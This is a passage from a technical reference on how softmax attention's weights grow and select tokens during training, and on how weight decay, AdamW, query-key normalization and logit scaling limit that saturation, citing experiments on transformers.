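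The loss function can also affect the path the weights take before their direction converges. Near saturation, an input whose optimal token has score $\gamma$ contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $|\ell'(\gamma)|\,\gamma$, if its other tokens score zero. If two inputs have optimal scores of 1 and 3, the higher-scoring input contributes three times as much under the linear loss, while the lower-scoring input contributes about 1.9 times as much under the logistic loss. Tarzanagh and colleagues saw trajectories lean toward different tokens in this way, even though both losses have the same limit. Two finite runs on the same data can therefore have noticeably different directions without contradicting the theorem.

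The alignment that Vasudeva and colleagues measured has a different weakness, which is that it could arise at the start of training. Suppose all tokens are orthogonal and equally long, and every input has the same scores. From $W = 0$, the first gradient step moves each input's attention toward its optimal token and away from the average of the others. This step is exactly in the max-margin direction, and it comes before any of the slow competition between inputs that the proof relies on. Their synthetic data aren't this symmetric, but the closer data are to this symmetry, the weaker a high cosine is as evidence about late training.

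Alignment is less reliable under squared error. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* describes one successful run in detail. The run used eight inputs of four tokens each, with 16 numbers per token, and took 40,000 steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001. As in the theorem, training changed only $W$, and a frozen first layer marked each token's predecessor. The direction of $W$ quickly aligned with the max-margin solution, and its norm grew at the predicted logarithmic rate.

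This problem was geometrically easy because each input has two wrong positions to suppress, which gives 16 constraints on a matrix with 256 entries. The smallest logit gap also grew slowly. At the predicted rate, training ten times as long adds only about 1.15 to it.

In other configurations, the cosine generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95 (angles of about 37 and 18 degrees) before the training budget ran out. The paper does not establish whether these runs were converging slowly or had settled on a different direction.

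Slow convergence could easily produce this result. If the model learned some inputs earlier than others, and those inputs kept a fixed lead in logit gap, the gaps would have to double for the angle to halve. Under squared loss, reaching a gap of 10 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching a gap of 5, so running the experiment for twice as long would not settle the question. Switching to normalized steps late in training would be more informative, because the gaps would then grow steadily. An angle that kept shrinking would suggest slow convergence, and one that stayed constant would suggest another limit.

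Attention can also put nearly all its weight on a single token when the cosine is in this range, as in the earlier example of a query vector 30 degrees from the max-margin direction (a cosine of 0.87).

### Attention in small transformers

Tarzanagh and colleagues also trained an ordinary vision transformer, ViT-base, from scratch on the CIFAR-10 image data set. Training lasted 400 epochs (passes through the data) at a fixed learning rate of 0.003. The model splits an image into 256 patches, and a special classification token gathers information from them. They averaged this token's attention over 12 heads and computed the soft sparsity of the result,

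$$\widehat{\mathrm{nnz}}(p) = \frac{\sum_i p_i}{\sum_i p_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

This is an effective number of attended tokens: it equals $k$ when attention is split evenly over $k$ tokens. The paper plots it as a share of the 256 patches, so lower values mean sparser attention. A few calculated cases show how to read the scale:

| Attention over 256 patches | Soft sparsity | Share of 256 |
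|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 256 | 1 |
| Average of 12 heads, each fully on a different patch | 12 | 0.047 |
| Four patches with 25% each | 4 | 0.016 |
| One patch with 50%, the rest uniform | 3.98 | 0.016 |
| One patch with 100% | 1 | 0.004 |

During training, the share fell while the norm of the last layer's key-query matrix rose. The attention maps were spread out and looked random at first, then concentrated on a few patches that help identify the object.

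We would expect this result from the theory, but it is weak evidence for it. An average over heads doesn't show how sparse each head is. The average of twelve heads that each select a different patch would look less sparse than one head that splits its attention among four patches, and the average can become sparser just because the heads start to agree. Attention concentrated on "a few patches" is also some way from selecting a single token.

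Weight norms also grow outside attention. Soudry and colleagues saw weights grow throughout training in a CIFAR-10 network without attention, and Vasudeva and colleagues saw parameter norms grow in various layers of a smaller vision transformer, also on CIFAR-10. One could test whether the larger norm sharpens attention by shrinking the trained key-query matrix to its initial norm and recomputing the attention maps. If the maps stayed equally sparse, the change in direction would be the main cause of the sparsity.

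Vasudeva and colleagues also compared optimizers on real data, though these runs are more informative about training speed than about attention. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI data set) and to detect toxic comments (CivilComments). Training was much faster with stochastic versions of normalized and Polyak steps than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and on MNLI these methods came close to Adam.

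Vision transformers trained more slowly with normalized steps than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, both on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Since the text and image models both use softmax attention, vanishing attention gradients can't fully explain the speedup on text. Vasudeva and colleagues leave explaining the difference to future work.

Multi-layer models can learn sharp selection when a task requires it. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* trained transformers with between 2 and 32 layers on its benchmark, using contexts of up to 1,024 tokens. Whenever a model solved the task, some heads had learned to attend to the previous token, and heads in later layers had learned to attend to the token after the match. Scores for both patterns rose close to 1 as the loss dropped sharply.

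In these models, selection increased abruptly after a plateau instead of growing logarithmically. The paper notes that its theory doesn't explain the sudden drop. Weights also don't have to diverge for the score to be near 1, because when the query is noisy, the best prediction uses logit gaps that are finite but can be large.

Varre and colleagues studied attention heads that select a single token even though the task doesn't obviously require it. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 13 mostly random tokens, in which only the final token can be predicted from an earlier pair. They counted a second-layer head as a sink head if it put over 90% of its attention on the first token at the random positions. They compared softmax, sigmoid and several other ways of turning logits into attention, testing each alternative to softmax with and without normalization.

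Sink heads were consistently more common when attention values were positive and normalized to sum to one. This fits the theory, in which tokens compete because their attention values share a fixed total. The sink heads also formed quickly, within runs of about 3,900 steps. A logit gap of 4.5 over ten equal competitors is enough to pass the threshold.

The choice of loss also mattered. When Varre and colleagues stopped penalizing predictions at the random positions, almost no sinks appeared with any type of attention. The polarizing mechanism may have had no gradient at those positions. Alternatively, sinks may help a head produce a steady output where it has nothing useful to retrieve, and the model may no longer have needed this. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Varre and colleagues also excluded runs with an accuracy of 95% or less on the predictable token,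 which could skew the comparison if some types of attention failed more often than others.

Their second experiment used a classification task in which any single token reveals the label. Uniform attention would solve it perfectly, so the task doesn't require sharp attention. After training, they took two inputs with different labels, swapped the token with the highest logit in each, and checked whether the predictions switched. They often did for the softmax model with one layer and one head. The effect weakened as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

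This is good evidence that one token can dominate a prediction even when that isn't necessary, but it doesn't show that attention selected one token. Each input has ten ordinary tokens. If their value vectors are equally strong, the exchanged token determines the prediction once it has more than half the attention. When the other nine tokens have equal attention scores, its score has to be only 2.2 higher than theirs. A token with less attention could also determine the prediction if training had given it a longer value vector.

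### What would count as a test of directional convergence

None of these transformer runs compares a key-query matrix with a max-margin solution. Directional convergence would produce rising norms and sparser attention maps, but both can also appear when a head's direction is still changing or has settled on one other than the max-margin direction.

*The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) measures the symmetry and directionality of key-query matrices in multi-layer models trained on text, images and audio. The matrices are highly symmetric in encoders, which learn from context on both sides, and strongly directional in decoders trained to predict the next token. Directionality here is a different property from convergence in direction, and neither score involves a max-margin solution.

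A convincing test would fix the prediction before training by computing the token scores, identifying the tokens that training should select and solving the margin problem for them. It would also use data on which the first gradient step points well away from that solution, so that a high final cosine couldn't be explained by the direction of the first step. Ideally, the data would also distinguish between rival predictions, such as the solutions with the smallest Frobenius norm and the smallest nuclear norm for separately trained key and query matrices.

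A direction that changes logarithmically always looks nearly settled between neighboring checkpoints, so the run has to cover several tenfold increases in training time.

Multi-layer models add another difficulty because the margin problem changes during training. The token vectors that enter a layer change as earlier layers train, and the scores change as later layers train. Researchers could avoid this by freezing everything in a trained model except one head's key-query matrix and continuing training. The inputs to that head would then stay fixed, and the margin problem would have a definite answer if some matrix separates the chosen tokens. The later layers would still be nonlinear, so the researchers would have to check that mixing in other tokens raises the loss. Even a clean result would apply only to one head in a frozen network, whereas ordinary training also updates the rest of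 the model.

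## What weight decay does to norm growth and selection

The divergence theorems do not cover weight decay, which developers use to train most large language models. Under plain gradient descent, shrinking the weights slightly at each step has the same effect as adding a penalty $\frac{k}{2}\|W\|^2$ to the loss, since the gradient of that penalty is $kW$. Any positive $k$ keeps the weights finite, so how close attention gets to selecting a single token depends on the norm the weights reach.

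### The balance point for a single matrix

The two-token model from the section on rates gives an exact answer, and the calculations here are again original to this reference. Suppose the two tokens differ in score by 1 (unit margin) and a single weight $w$ equals the logit gap (unit gain). With the linear loss, training minimizes $-p + \frac{k}{2}w^2$, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The derivative is zero when

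$$p(1-p) = kw.$$

The left side, the pull of the loss toward a larger gap, decays exponentially as $w$ grows, while the right side, the pull of the penalty, grows in proportion to $w$. They are equal at exactly one value of $w$.

| Penalty strength $k$ | Weight size $w$ | Peak probability | $ct$ to the same gap without a penalty | Angle from max-margin with two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.33 | 0.965 | 35 | 12.6° |
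| 0.001 | 5.24 | 0.995 | 200 | 9.1° |
| 0.0001 | 7.23 | 0.9993 | 1,400 | 7.1° |

For other scores and token vectors, $k/c$ replaces $k$ and the logit gap replaces $w$, where $c$ is the same constant as before. Inputs with larger score differences therefore get sharper attention under the same penalty.

The fourth column shows that the penalty works much like early stopping. At $k = 0.0001$, a run that ends well before $ct = 1{,}400$ looks almost the same with or without the penalty, and a longer run with the penalty gains almost nothing from the extra steps.

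Under Theorem 1's assumptions, the minimizer's direction approaches the max-margin direction as $k$ goes to zero. The theorem's result on constrained minimizers applies here because the minimizer for a given $k$ also has the lowest loss among all matrices of its own norm or smaller.

At any fixed $k$, however, the direction can stay wrong forever. The last column uses the earlier two-input example, where the first input's tokens differ ten times as much in score as the second's. The loss is summed over both inputs, and the slower input has the gap and peak probability listed in the same row. At $k = 0.001$ the two gaps settle at 7.23 and 5.24, which puts the direction about 9 degrees from the diagonal. Without a penalty, further training would slowly close this angle, but with the penalty the gradient at this point is zero.

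Long contexts add a second balance point where training can stop. Take 1,000 orthogonal tokens of length one, with equal scores for all but the best. At $k = 0.01$, the best token has 90% of the attention at one balance point and only 0.11% at another. Training from $W = 0$ stops at the second, because $p(1-p)$ is only about 0.001 under uniform attention and the penalty soon cancels such a small gradient. Training gets past this point only if $k$ is below about $e/T$, or 0.0027 for 1,000 tokens. Weight decay can therefore prevent an untrained head from learning to select a token, even when it would barely affect a head that already does.

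### Decay on separate key and query matrices

In a transformer, weight decay acts on the key and query matrices, not on their product. The two-token model can include this by writing $w = ab$, with a penalty of $\frac{k}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$. The two derivatives are zero when

$$p(1-p)\,b = ka, \qquad p(1-p)\,a = kb.$$

Unless both factors are zero, these equations require $a = b$ and

$$p(1-p) = k.$$

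The penalty at such a point equals $kw$, so its gradient with respect to the gap $w$ is $k$, regardless of the gap's size. With a single weight, the gradient grows with $w$, so the factored version ends up with sharper attention when $k$ is small. The factored version reaches peak probabilities of 0.990, 0.9990 and 0.9999 when $k$ is 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, respectively.

Strong penalties have the opposite effect. Since $p(1-p)$ can't exceed $1/4$, the equation has no solution for $k$ above $1/4$, so both factors shrink to zero and attention becomes uniform. At $k = 0.3$, a single weight would still give the better token 67.5% of the attention, but the factored model gives it 50%.

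For 1,000 tokens and $k = 0.01$, the equation has solutions at $p = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$, and the lower one is a tipping point. When the factors start out equal, the best token's share of attention rises to 99% if it starts above 1%. If it starts below 1%, as it does under uniform attention, the factors decay to zero.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved the general version. For $W = W_K^\top W_Q$, leaving out the constant divisor,

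$$\|W\|_* \le \tfrac12\big(\|W_K\|^2 + \|W_Q\|^2\big),$$

where $\|W\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The two sides are equal when $W_K W_K^\top = W_Q W_Q^\top$, which is the matrix version of $a^2 = b^2$. Every stationary point of the penalized loss satisfies this condition. At a local minimum, the product $W$ also locally minimizes the original loss plus $k\|W\|_*$, among matrices of the rank that the factors allow.

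The equivalence matters long before training converges. Under gradient flow, the loss contributes equally to the growth of $W_K W_K^\top$ and $W_Q W_Q^\top$, so only weight decay changes their difference, shrinking it as $e^{-2kt}$. If the norms of the factors stay bounded, the gap between the two penalized losses therefore shrinks exponentially for any differentiable loss.

A nuclear-norm penalty tends to remove directions. Kobayashi and colleagues show this with a two-layer linear network whose target has singular values $s_i$. With enough hidden units, training with weight decay $k$ on the two factors reduces each $s_i$ to $s_i - k$, or to zero if $s_i \le k$. For targets of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and $k = 0.5$, the first two become zero and the others become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The same weight decay on a single matrix divides all five by 1.5 and leaves the rank unchanged. The collapse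 to uniform attention above $k = 1/4$ is the same thresholding in a model with only one direction.

Weight decay on the factors also changes the direction the weights approach as $k$ goes to zero. By the argument behind Theorem 1, the minimizers should approach a solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Sheen and colleagues found the same kind of solution for factored training without decay, so vanishing decay would reinforce the bias that factored training already has.

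### Rank in trained transformers

Kobayashi and colleagues measure rank in trained models by counting how many of the largest singular values it takes to reach 95% of the sum of all singular values. They divide this count by the total number of singular values and call the result the pseudo-rank.

Their smallest experiment used a two-layer, attention-only transformer that had to recall which of 20 tokens was paired with a given one. They trained it with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step, and randomized 5% of the labels. Stronger decay on the attention layers lowered the pseudo-rank and made the matrices meet the balance condition sooner.

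They then trained 125-million-parameter language models on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text collection, varying weight decay separately for the attention and feedforward layers. Rank again fell as attention decay rose. A decay of 0.1, a common setting for large models, gave a noticeably lower rank than no decay. A Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

Attention decay had a small effect on language modeling. With feedforward decay at its best value of 0.25, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 11.63 without attention decay, 11.52 at 0.1 and 11.58 at 0.25. Feedforward decay had a larger effect. Raising it from 0 to 0.25, with attention decay fixed at 0.1, lowered perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52.

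Kobayashi and colleagues also examined the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. Matching rows of its key and query matrices had nearly equal norms, and the two sides of the nuclear-norm inequality were almost equal in every head. They present this as evidence that decay had regularized the rank of LLaMA 2 during training. This evidence is weaker than the experiments that vary decay, because large random key and query matrices drawn at the same scale nearly meet the balance condition before any training, and their equation implies that gradient flow without decay leaves any imbalance unchanged.

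The results of a larger follow-up only partly agree. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with up to 4 billion parameters at different decay strengths. Stronger decay again lowered the rank of the key-query product, by roughly half at a decay of 1.0. But at the default of 0.1 the product was nearly full rank, as it was in the fully trained OLMo-2 1B model. The product of the value and output matrices stayed close to full rank even at 1.0.

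Neither paper explains why a weight decay of 0.1 noticeably reduced the rank in one set of models but barely reduced it in the other. Differences in training setup are one possible reason, since the effect of the same decay can vary considerably with the learning rate and the number of steps.

Rank is an indirect measure of token selection. A rank-one matrix selects a single token if its only singular value is large enough, while a full-rank matrix with small singular values leaves attention nearly uniform. These experiments support the claim that weight decay favors fewer directions, but they don't show whether it makes attention softer.

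### How decay works in AdamW

AdamW first takes an ordinary Adam step and then subtracts a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of each weight, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay setting. If the gradients vanished, the weights would shrink by a factor of $e$ every

$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}$$

steps. With $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this time scale is about 33,000 steps. Logits shrink twice as fast, because decay acts on both the key and the query matrix.

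When the learning rate varies, the total shrinkage depends on $\lambda$ times the sum of the learning rates over all steps. For 100,000 steps on a cosine schedule that peaks at 0.0003, that sum is 15. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a weight that received no gradient would keep $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%, of its size. In a run of a few thousand steps at the same rates, the weight would lose almost nothing.

This may help explain why the best weight decay in Han and colleagues' sweeps depended on training length. With 20 training tokens per parameter, values between 0.5 and 1.0 gave the lowest validation loss. With 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 did better than 0.3 or 1.0.

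The setting $\lambda$ isn't the penalty strength $k$ from the two-token model, because Adam divides the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Let $g$ be the average gradient for one weight $\theta$ and $r$ that typical size, including noise from sampling batches. The Adam step and the decay cancel on average when

$$\frac{g}{r} = -\lambda\theta.$$

If noise dominates, $r$ is roughly constant, and decay acts like a squared-norm penalty of strength $k = \lambda r$. For example, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a typical gradient of 0.001, $k$ is only 0.0001. Kobayashi and colleagues likewise found that, under simplifying assumptions, AdamW has the same equilibria as a penalized loss with a different strength.

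Without noise, $r$ equals $|g|$, and the balance becomes $|\theta| = 1/\lambda$ however small the gradient is. In the two-token model with a single weight, $\lambda = 0.1$ therefore lets the gap grow to 10 and the peak probability to 99.995%, whereas gradient descent with a penalty of $k = 0.1$ would stop at 82%.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved a general version of the noise-free result. They assume full-batch gradients, learning rates that never increase but have an infinite sum, and Adam averaging constants that satisfy $\beta_1 \le \beta_2 < 1$. If the weights converge under AdamW, their limit satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the original loss with every weight between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$. If the loss is also convex, the limit minimizes it within those bounds.

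The theorem limits how large the attention weights can grow, but the limit is very high. At $\lambda = 0.1$, each entry of the key and query matrices can be as large as 10. With normalized 768-dimensional token vectors and 64-dimensional keys, weights within this limit can produce a difference of nearly a billion between the highest and lowest logits. Selecting one of 1,000 tokens requires a gap of only about 12.

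Noisy gradients keep real weights much smaller. If Adam's updates had random signs and typical size 1 before multiplication by the learning rate, the weights would settle at a typical size of $\sqrt{\eta/(2\lambda)}$, about 0.04 at the settings above. In the same 768-number layer, random matrices with weights of that size give typical attention logits of only about 1.2. A head can select a token against this decay only if its gradients keep a consistent direction.

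### Runs that vary the decay

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, tested whether weight decay stops norm growth. In preliminary experiments, they trained small language models for one pass through Wikitext-2 over a grid of learning rates and AdamW decay values. Large decay values stopped the growth, but the common default of 0.01 did not. They write that the threshold is between 0.001 and 0.01, which is hard to reconcile with growth at 0.01 unless the threshold is at the very top of that range.

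With the default learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.01 has a time scale of 100,000 steps. One pass through a data set as small as Wikitext-2 takes far fewer steps, so these runs couldn't show where the norm would level off. The norm tracked in these runs also covers all of the model's parameters, so it can grow even if the key-query matrices don't.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-style models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters on 5 billion tokens and measured their attention directly. They counted a head as a sink head if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average over 64-token sequences.

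| Decay $\lambda$ | Sink heads | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.01 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.7% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.1% | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

AdamW's time scale can explain why the results in the table barely change at small weight decays. Gu and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and a cosine schedule, so the learning rates add up to about 4. Over the whole run, a decay of 0.1 would shrink a weight that gets no gradient updates by only a third. A decay of 0.5 would shrink it by 86%, and a decay of 5.0 would shrink it almost to zero. At 5.0 the sinks disappear and the loss is much higher, which fits the collapse toward uniform attention in the factored model.

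The rise between 0.1 and 0.5 is more surprising, since the two-token model predicts softer attention under stronger decay. The nuclear-norm effect might explain the rise, because it removes weakly supported directions and keeps strong ones, and the match between most queries and the first token's key may be one of the strong ones. In LLaMA 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys were unusually small but closely aligned with the queries, so sinks there came from the angle between the vectors, not their length. No experiment has tested the nuclear-norm explanation.

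The sink threshold of 30% is also far below full selection. With 63 equal competitors, a head reaches it at a logit gap of 3.3. More sink heads therefore means that more heads favor the first token, not necessarily that any of them attend to it alone.

Decay could also undo selection that a head has already learned. Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, consider this possibility for grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and generalizes only much later. They prove that the gradient on each attention logit is at most

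$$2L_f\,\|W_V\|\sqrt{2\mathcal{L}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $W_V$ the value matrix and $L_f$ a limit on how sharply the later layers respond to their input. Once those layers have memorized the data, the loss is nearly zero and attention gets almost no gradient. Hidajat and colleagues conjecture that decay then shrinks the variance of the logits and moves softmax attention toward uniform.

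In the runs that trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, the learning rate was 0.001 and the weight decay was 1.0, so the time scale of decay is 1,000 steps. With no gradient, a logit gap of 10 would fall to about 1.4 in that time. The ranking of the tokens wouldn't change, since decay alone only rescales $W$. But as attention softened, the loss would probably rise and bring back some gradient, so the gap might not shrink to zero.

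The experiments don't confirm the conjecture. Hidajat and colleagues track the Kullback–Leibler divergence between attention and an ideal pattern that splits it evenly between the two numbers to be added. Uniform attention over the five tokens would have a divergence of $\ln 2.5$, or about 0.92. In their runs, the divergence had largely collapsed before test accuracy rose, so by then attention had concentrated on the two numbers. Attention could still have passed through a more uniform phase earlier, and plotting the variance of the logits would show whether it did.

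They also derive a waiting time of $\frac{2}{\lambda'}\ln(\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|/r_{\max})$ before generalization can begin, where $\lambda'$ is the shrinkage rate per step, $\theta_{\text{mem}}$ the later layers' weights after memorization, and $r_{\max}$ the largest norm that allows generalization. Under their inequality, the norm falls at least this fast, so the formula gives an upper bound on the time the norm takes to reach $r_{\max}$, although they call it a lower bound on the wait.

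Norms also grow without weight decay under newer optimizers. In *Muown*, Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) trained a 500-million-parameter transformer with Muon and saw the largest singular values of its attention and feedforward matrices drift upward because the row norms grew. When Lion and colleagues fixed the row norms at their initial values, the steady growth in singular values disappeared.

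With Muon, a sweep of weight decay from 0 to 0.3 on a 124-million-parameter model gave the best perplexity at 0.1. The benefit didn't hold consistently in larger models. At 2.7 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.001, perplexity was 10.01 with a decay of 0.1 and 9.82 without decay. Perplexity measures prediction, so we can't tell from it alone whether the decayed models had smaller logit gaps or softer attention.

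## What normalization and logit limits do to saturation

Weight decay shrinks the key and query matrices but doesn't cap the attention logits. Several other methods do cap them, and whether this prevents saturation depends on how high the cap is and which quantities training can still increase.

Layer normalization of the inputs leaves $W$ free to grow, so it is not one of these methods. The divergence theorems already assume token vectors of fixed length, so normalizing the inputs does not weaken them.

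### The ceiling under query-key normalization

Query-key normalization acts one step later, on the queries and keys themselves. Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, divided each query and key by its length and multiplied their dot product by a learned scale $g$. The logit of token $j$ is then

$$z_j = g\cos\theta_j,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the query and that token's key. Every logit lies between $-g$ and $g$, so no logit gap can exceed $2g$. The selected token does best when its key points along the query and every other key points the opposite way. Putting a gap of $2g$ into the earlier formula for equal competitors gives a ceiling on any attention probability:

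$$p \le \frac{1}{1+(T-1)e^{-2g}}.$$

With $g = 3$ and 1,000 tokens, the ceiling is about 0.29, however long training lasts. A ceiling of 0.99 requires $g$ of at least 5.75.

A head can reach this ceiling only if all the competing tokens have the same key, so it can't tell them apart. Suppose instead that the head must be able to select any of the $T$ tokens, using a different query for each. The difference between one key and the mean of the others is $T/(T-1)$ times that key's distance from the mean of all the keys. Unit vectors lie, on average, at most a distance of 1 from their mean. The average gap is therefore at most $gT/(T-1)$, about half of $2g$, and at least one token's gap is no larger than this bound.

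| Scale $g$ | Tokens | Ceiling for a single query | Ceiling for the hardest token to select |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.29 |
| 11.3 | 1,000 | 0.9999999 | 0.988 |
| 11.3 | 1,000,000 | 0.99985 | 0.076 |

The scale of 11.3 comes from a version of normalization, used in many current models, that divides each vector by its root mean square (RMS) instead of its length. A vector with $d$ entries then has length $\sqrt d$. After the usual division by $\sqrt d$, the largest possible logit is $\sqrt d$, or about 11.3 for heads of size 128 with unit gains. One query can still put 99.985% of its attention on one of a million tokens.

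This kind of normalization stops growth in the raw queries and keys from causing saturation, but a logit gap of 22.6 is still more than enough to saturate the softmax. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes a small language model that uses it, therefore overstates its effect in claiming that it prevents saturation regardless of the scale of the queries and keys. The paper's printed formula also leaves out the division by $\sqrt d$. Without that division, the largest logit would be 128 for heads of that size.

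Henry and colleagues chose a starting scale large enough to allow sharp attention. They set it to $\log_2(L^2 - L)$, where $L$ is the 97.5th percentile of training sequence lengths. In their translation data $L$ was between 72 and 79, which gives a scale of about 12.4. At that scale, a key aligned with the query gets more than 99.9% of the attention if the other keys are perpendicular to the query.

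They nevertheless saw more diffuse attention with normalization in the four heads they compared, though they note that the comparison wasn't systematic. Normalization may have led training to different attention patterns, since the ceiling can't explain the difference at scales like these.

### Norm growth without saturation

Multiplying $W_Q$ or $W_K$ by a positive constant no longer changes any logit, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. The loss is therefore flat along the direction of $W_Q$, which makes its gradient perpendicular to $W_Q$. By Pythagoras' theorem, a gradient step of length $\eta$ changes the norm to

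$$\sqrt{\|W_Q\|^2 + \eta^2}.$$

If every step has this length, the norm grows like $\eta\sqrt t$ even if attention stays diffuse. Under gradient flow, where the steps are infinitely small, the norm doesn't grow. A rising key or query norm is therefore no longer evidence of sharper attention.

Normalization can also change which token a head selects. Dividing the query by its length rescales all of that query's logits equally, but dividing each key by its length affects each token differently. For example, a query of length 1 might have cosine 0.3 with a key of length 10 and cosine 0.9 with a key of length 2. The raw dot products are 3 and 1.8, so the first token gets the larger weight. After normalization they are 0.3 and 0.9, so the second token does. The logits are also no longer a function of the product $W$ alone, because a key's length depends on $W_K$ separately.

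A learned scale can bring unlimited growth back. Suppose there are two tokens with opposite keys, one aligned with the query, and training changes only $g$. The gap is $D = 2g$, and under the linear loss it follows the equation from the two-token model,

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = 4\Delta\,p(1-p),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in token score. The gap grows like $\log t$ again, except that the growing parameter is now $g$ instead of $W$.

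The RMS version usually has a learned gain for each entry of the query and key vectors. The largest logit is then at most $\sqrt d$ times the largest product of a query gain and its matching key gain. In a head of size 128, doubling all the gains from 1 to 2 raises the limit from 11.3 to 45.

In *QK-Normed MLA*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this growth in a 400-million-parameter model trained with Muon on 100 billion tokens. The largest attention logit rose more and more slowly early in training, then plateaued. They attribute the rise to the gains, since normalization had removed the direct effect of raw query and key lengths. The plateau doesn't prove that the logit has a finite limit, especially since the learning rate decayed towards the end of the run.

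With query-key normalization, the gains set the ceiling on the logits, but developers often exempt gains and other one-dimensional parameters from weight decay, as Yoshihara did when training GPT-2 models. The gains are then free to grow. Decay on the query and key matrices has no direct effect on the logits, because normalization removes the matrices' scale. It still has an indirect effect, because a step of a given length rotates a smaller matrix further.

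*nGPT* (2024) normalizes the query and key matrices as well as the vectors they produce. The matrix norms are then constant, and only a learned scale can raise the limit on the logits.

### Spreading in longer contexts

If logits stay within fixed limits, each token's probability eventually falls like $1/T$ as the context length $T$ grows. Veličković and colleagues proved that this also happens in transformers without query-key normalization, as long as the vocabulary is finite and the trained weights are fixed. Attention outputs are averages and the other layers are continuous functions, so the token vectors in each layer, and therefore the logits, stay within bounds that don't depend on the context length.

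This is compatible with the divergence theorems, which assume fixed inputs and infinitely long training. A large enough $W$ can select one token from a fixed context, but the same $W$ no longer does so once the context is long enough.

The context length at which this happens can be far beyond practical use. With RMS normalization, heads of size 128 and unit gains, the single-query ceiling doesn't fall below one half until about 6.7 billion tokens. The length is much shorter in the more ordinary case where the other keys point in random directions. Their logits then vary by about 1 around zero, and a perfectly aligned token drops below half of the attention at around 50,000 tokens.

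Veličković and colleagues asked Google's language model Gemma 2B for the largest number in lists of increasing length. As the lists grew, attention in the first block's heads tended to spread out, as measured by its entropy. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, is zero when one token has all the attention and $\ln T$ when attention is uniform over $T$ tokens, so part of the increase in entropy could reflect the higher maximum for longer lists.

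Multiplying the logits by a factor that grows like $\log T$ can prevent the spreading. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, analyzed this in a model without trained matrices, where each token's query, key and value are its own vector scaled to length one. In the simplest case, every pair of different tokens has the same dot product $\rho$. A token's own logit therefore exceeds each of the others by $\gamma(1-\rho)\ln T$ if the scaling factor is $\gamma\ln T$. Its attention to itself is

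$$p = \frac{1}{1+(T-1)\,T^{-\gamma(1-\rho)}}.$$

The result depends on whether $\gamma(1-\rho)$ is above or below 1. For $\rho = 0.5$, the threshold is $\gamma = 2$:

| $\gamma$ | $p$ with 1,000 tokens | $p$ with 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 99.9% |

Below the threshold, attention becomes uniform and all the tokens collapse toward one direction. Above it, each token attends only to itself, and the layer passes its input through unchanged. Chen and colleagues also prove that when the dot products are more varied, there can be a middle range in which attention concentrates on a small subset of relevant tokens.

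Their result supports the logarithmic factors in the Qwen models, SSMax and SWAN-GPT, while YaRN uses $(\log T)^2$. But the right rate depends on the distribution of the logits. If they are independent Gaussians, a factor of order $\sqrt{\log T}$ is enough, because the largest of $T$ such logits already grows like $\sqrt{\log T}$.

Scaling by $\log T$ keeps an existing selection from weakening, but it can't correct a wrong one. Veličković and colleagues point out that setting the softmax temperature to zero in a trained model can reduce accuracy, because on larger inputs the wrong item is more likely to have the highest logit.

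### Why engineers limit logits

Engineers limit logits mainly to keep training stable, and preserving diffuse attention is at most a secondary aim. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found that unstable training occurs together with a sharp drop in attention entropy, which they call entropy collapse. They also proved a lower bound on entropy that behaves like $T\sigma e^{-\sigma}$ for large $\sigma$ and $T$, where $\sigma$ measures the size of the attention weights by their largest singular values.

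The equal-competitor formula suggests where this expression comes from. At a large logit gap $D$, the losing tokens share a probability of about $Te^{-D}$, and the entropy is about $T(D+1)e^{-D}$. For 1,000 tokens, the entropy falls from 6.9 under uniform attention to about 0.005 at a gap of 15. The bound shows that attention must stay somewhat spread out when the weights are small, and that it can collapse onto one token when they are large, though it need not.

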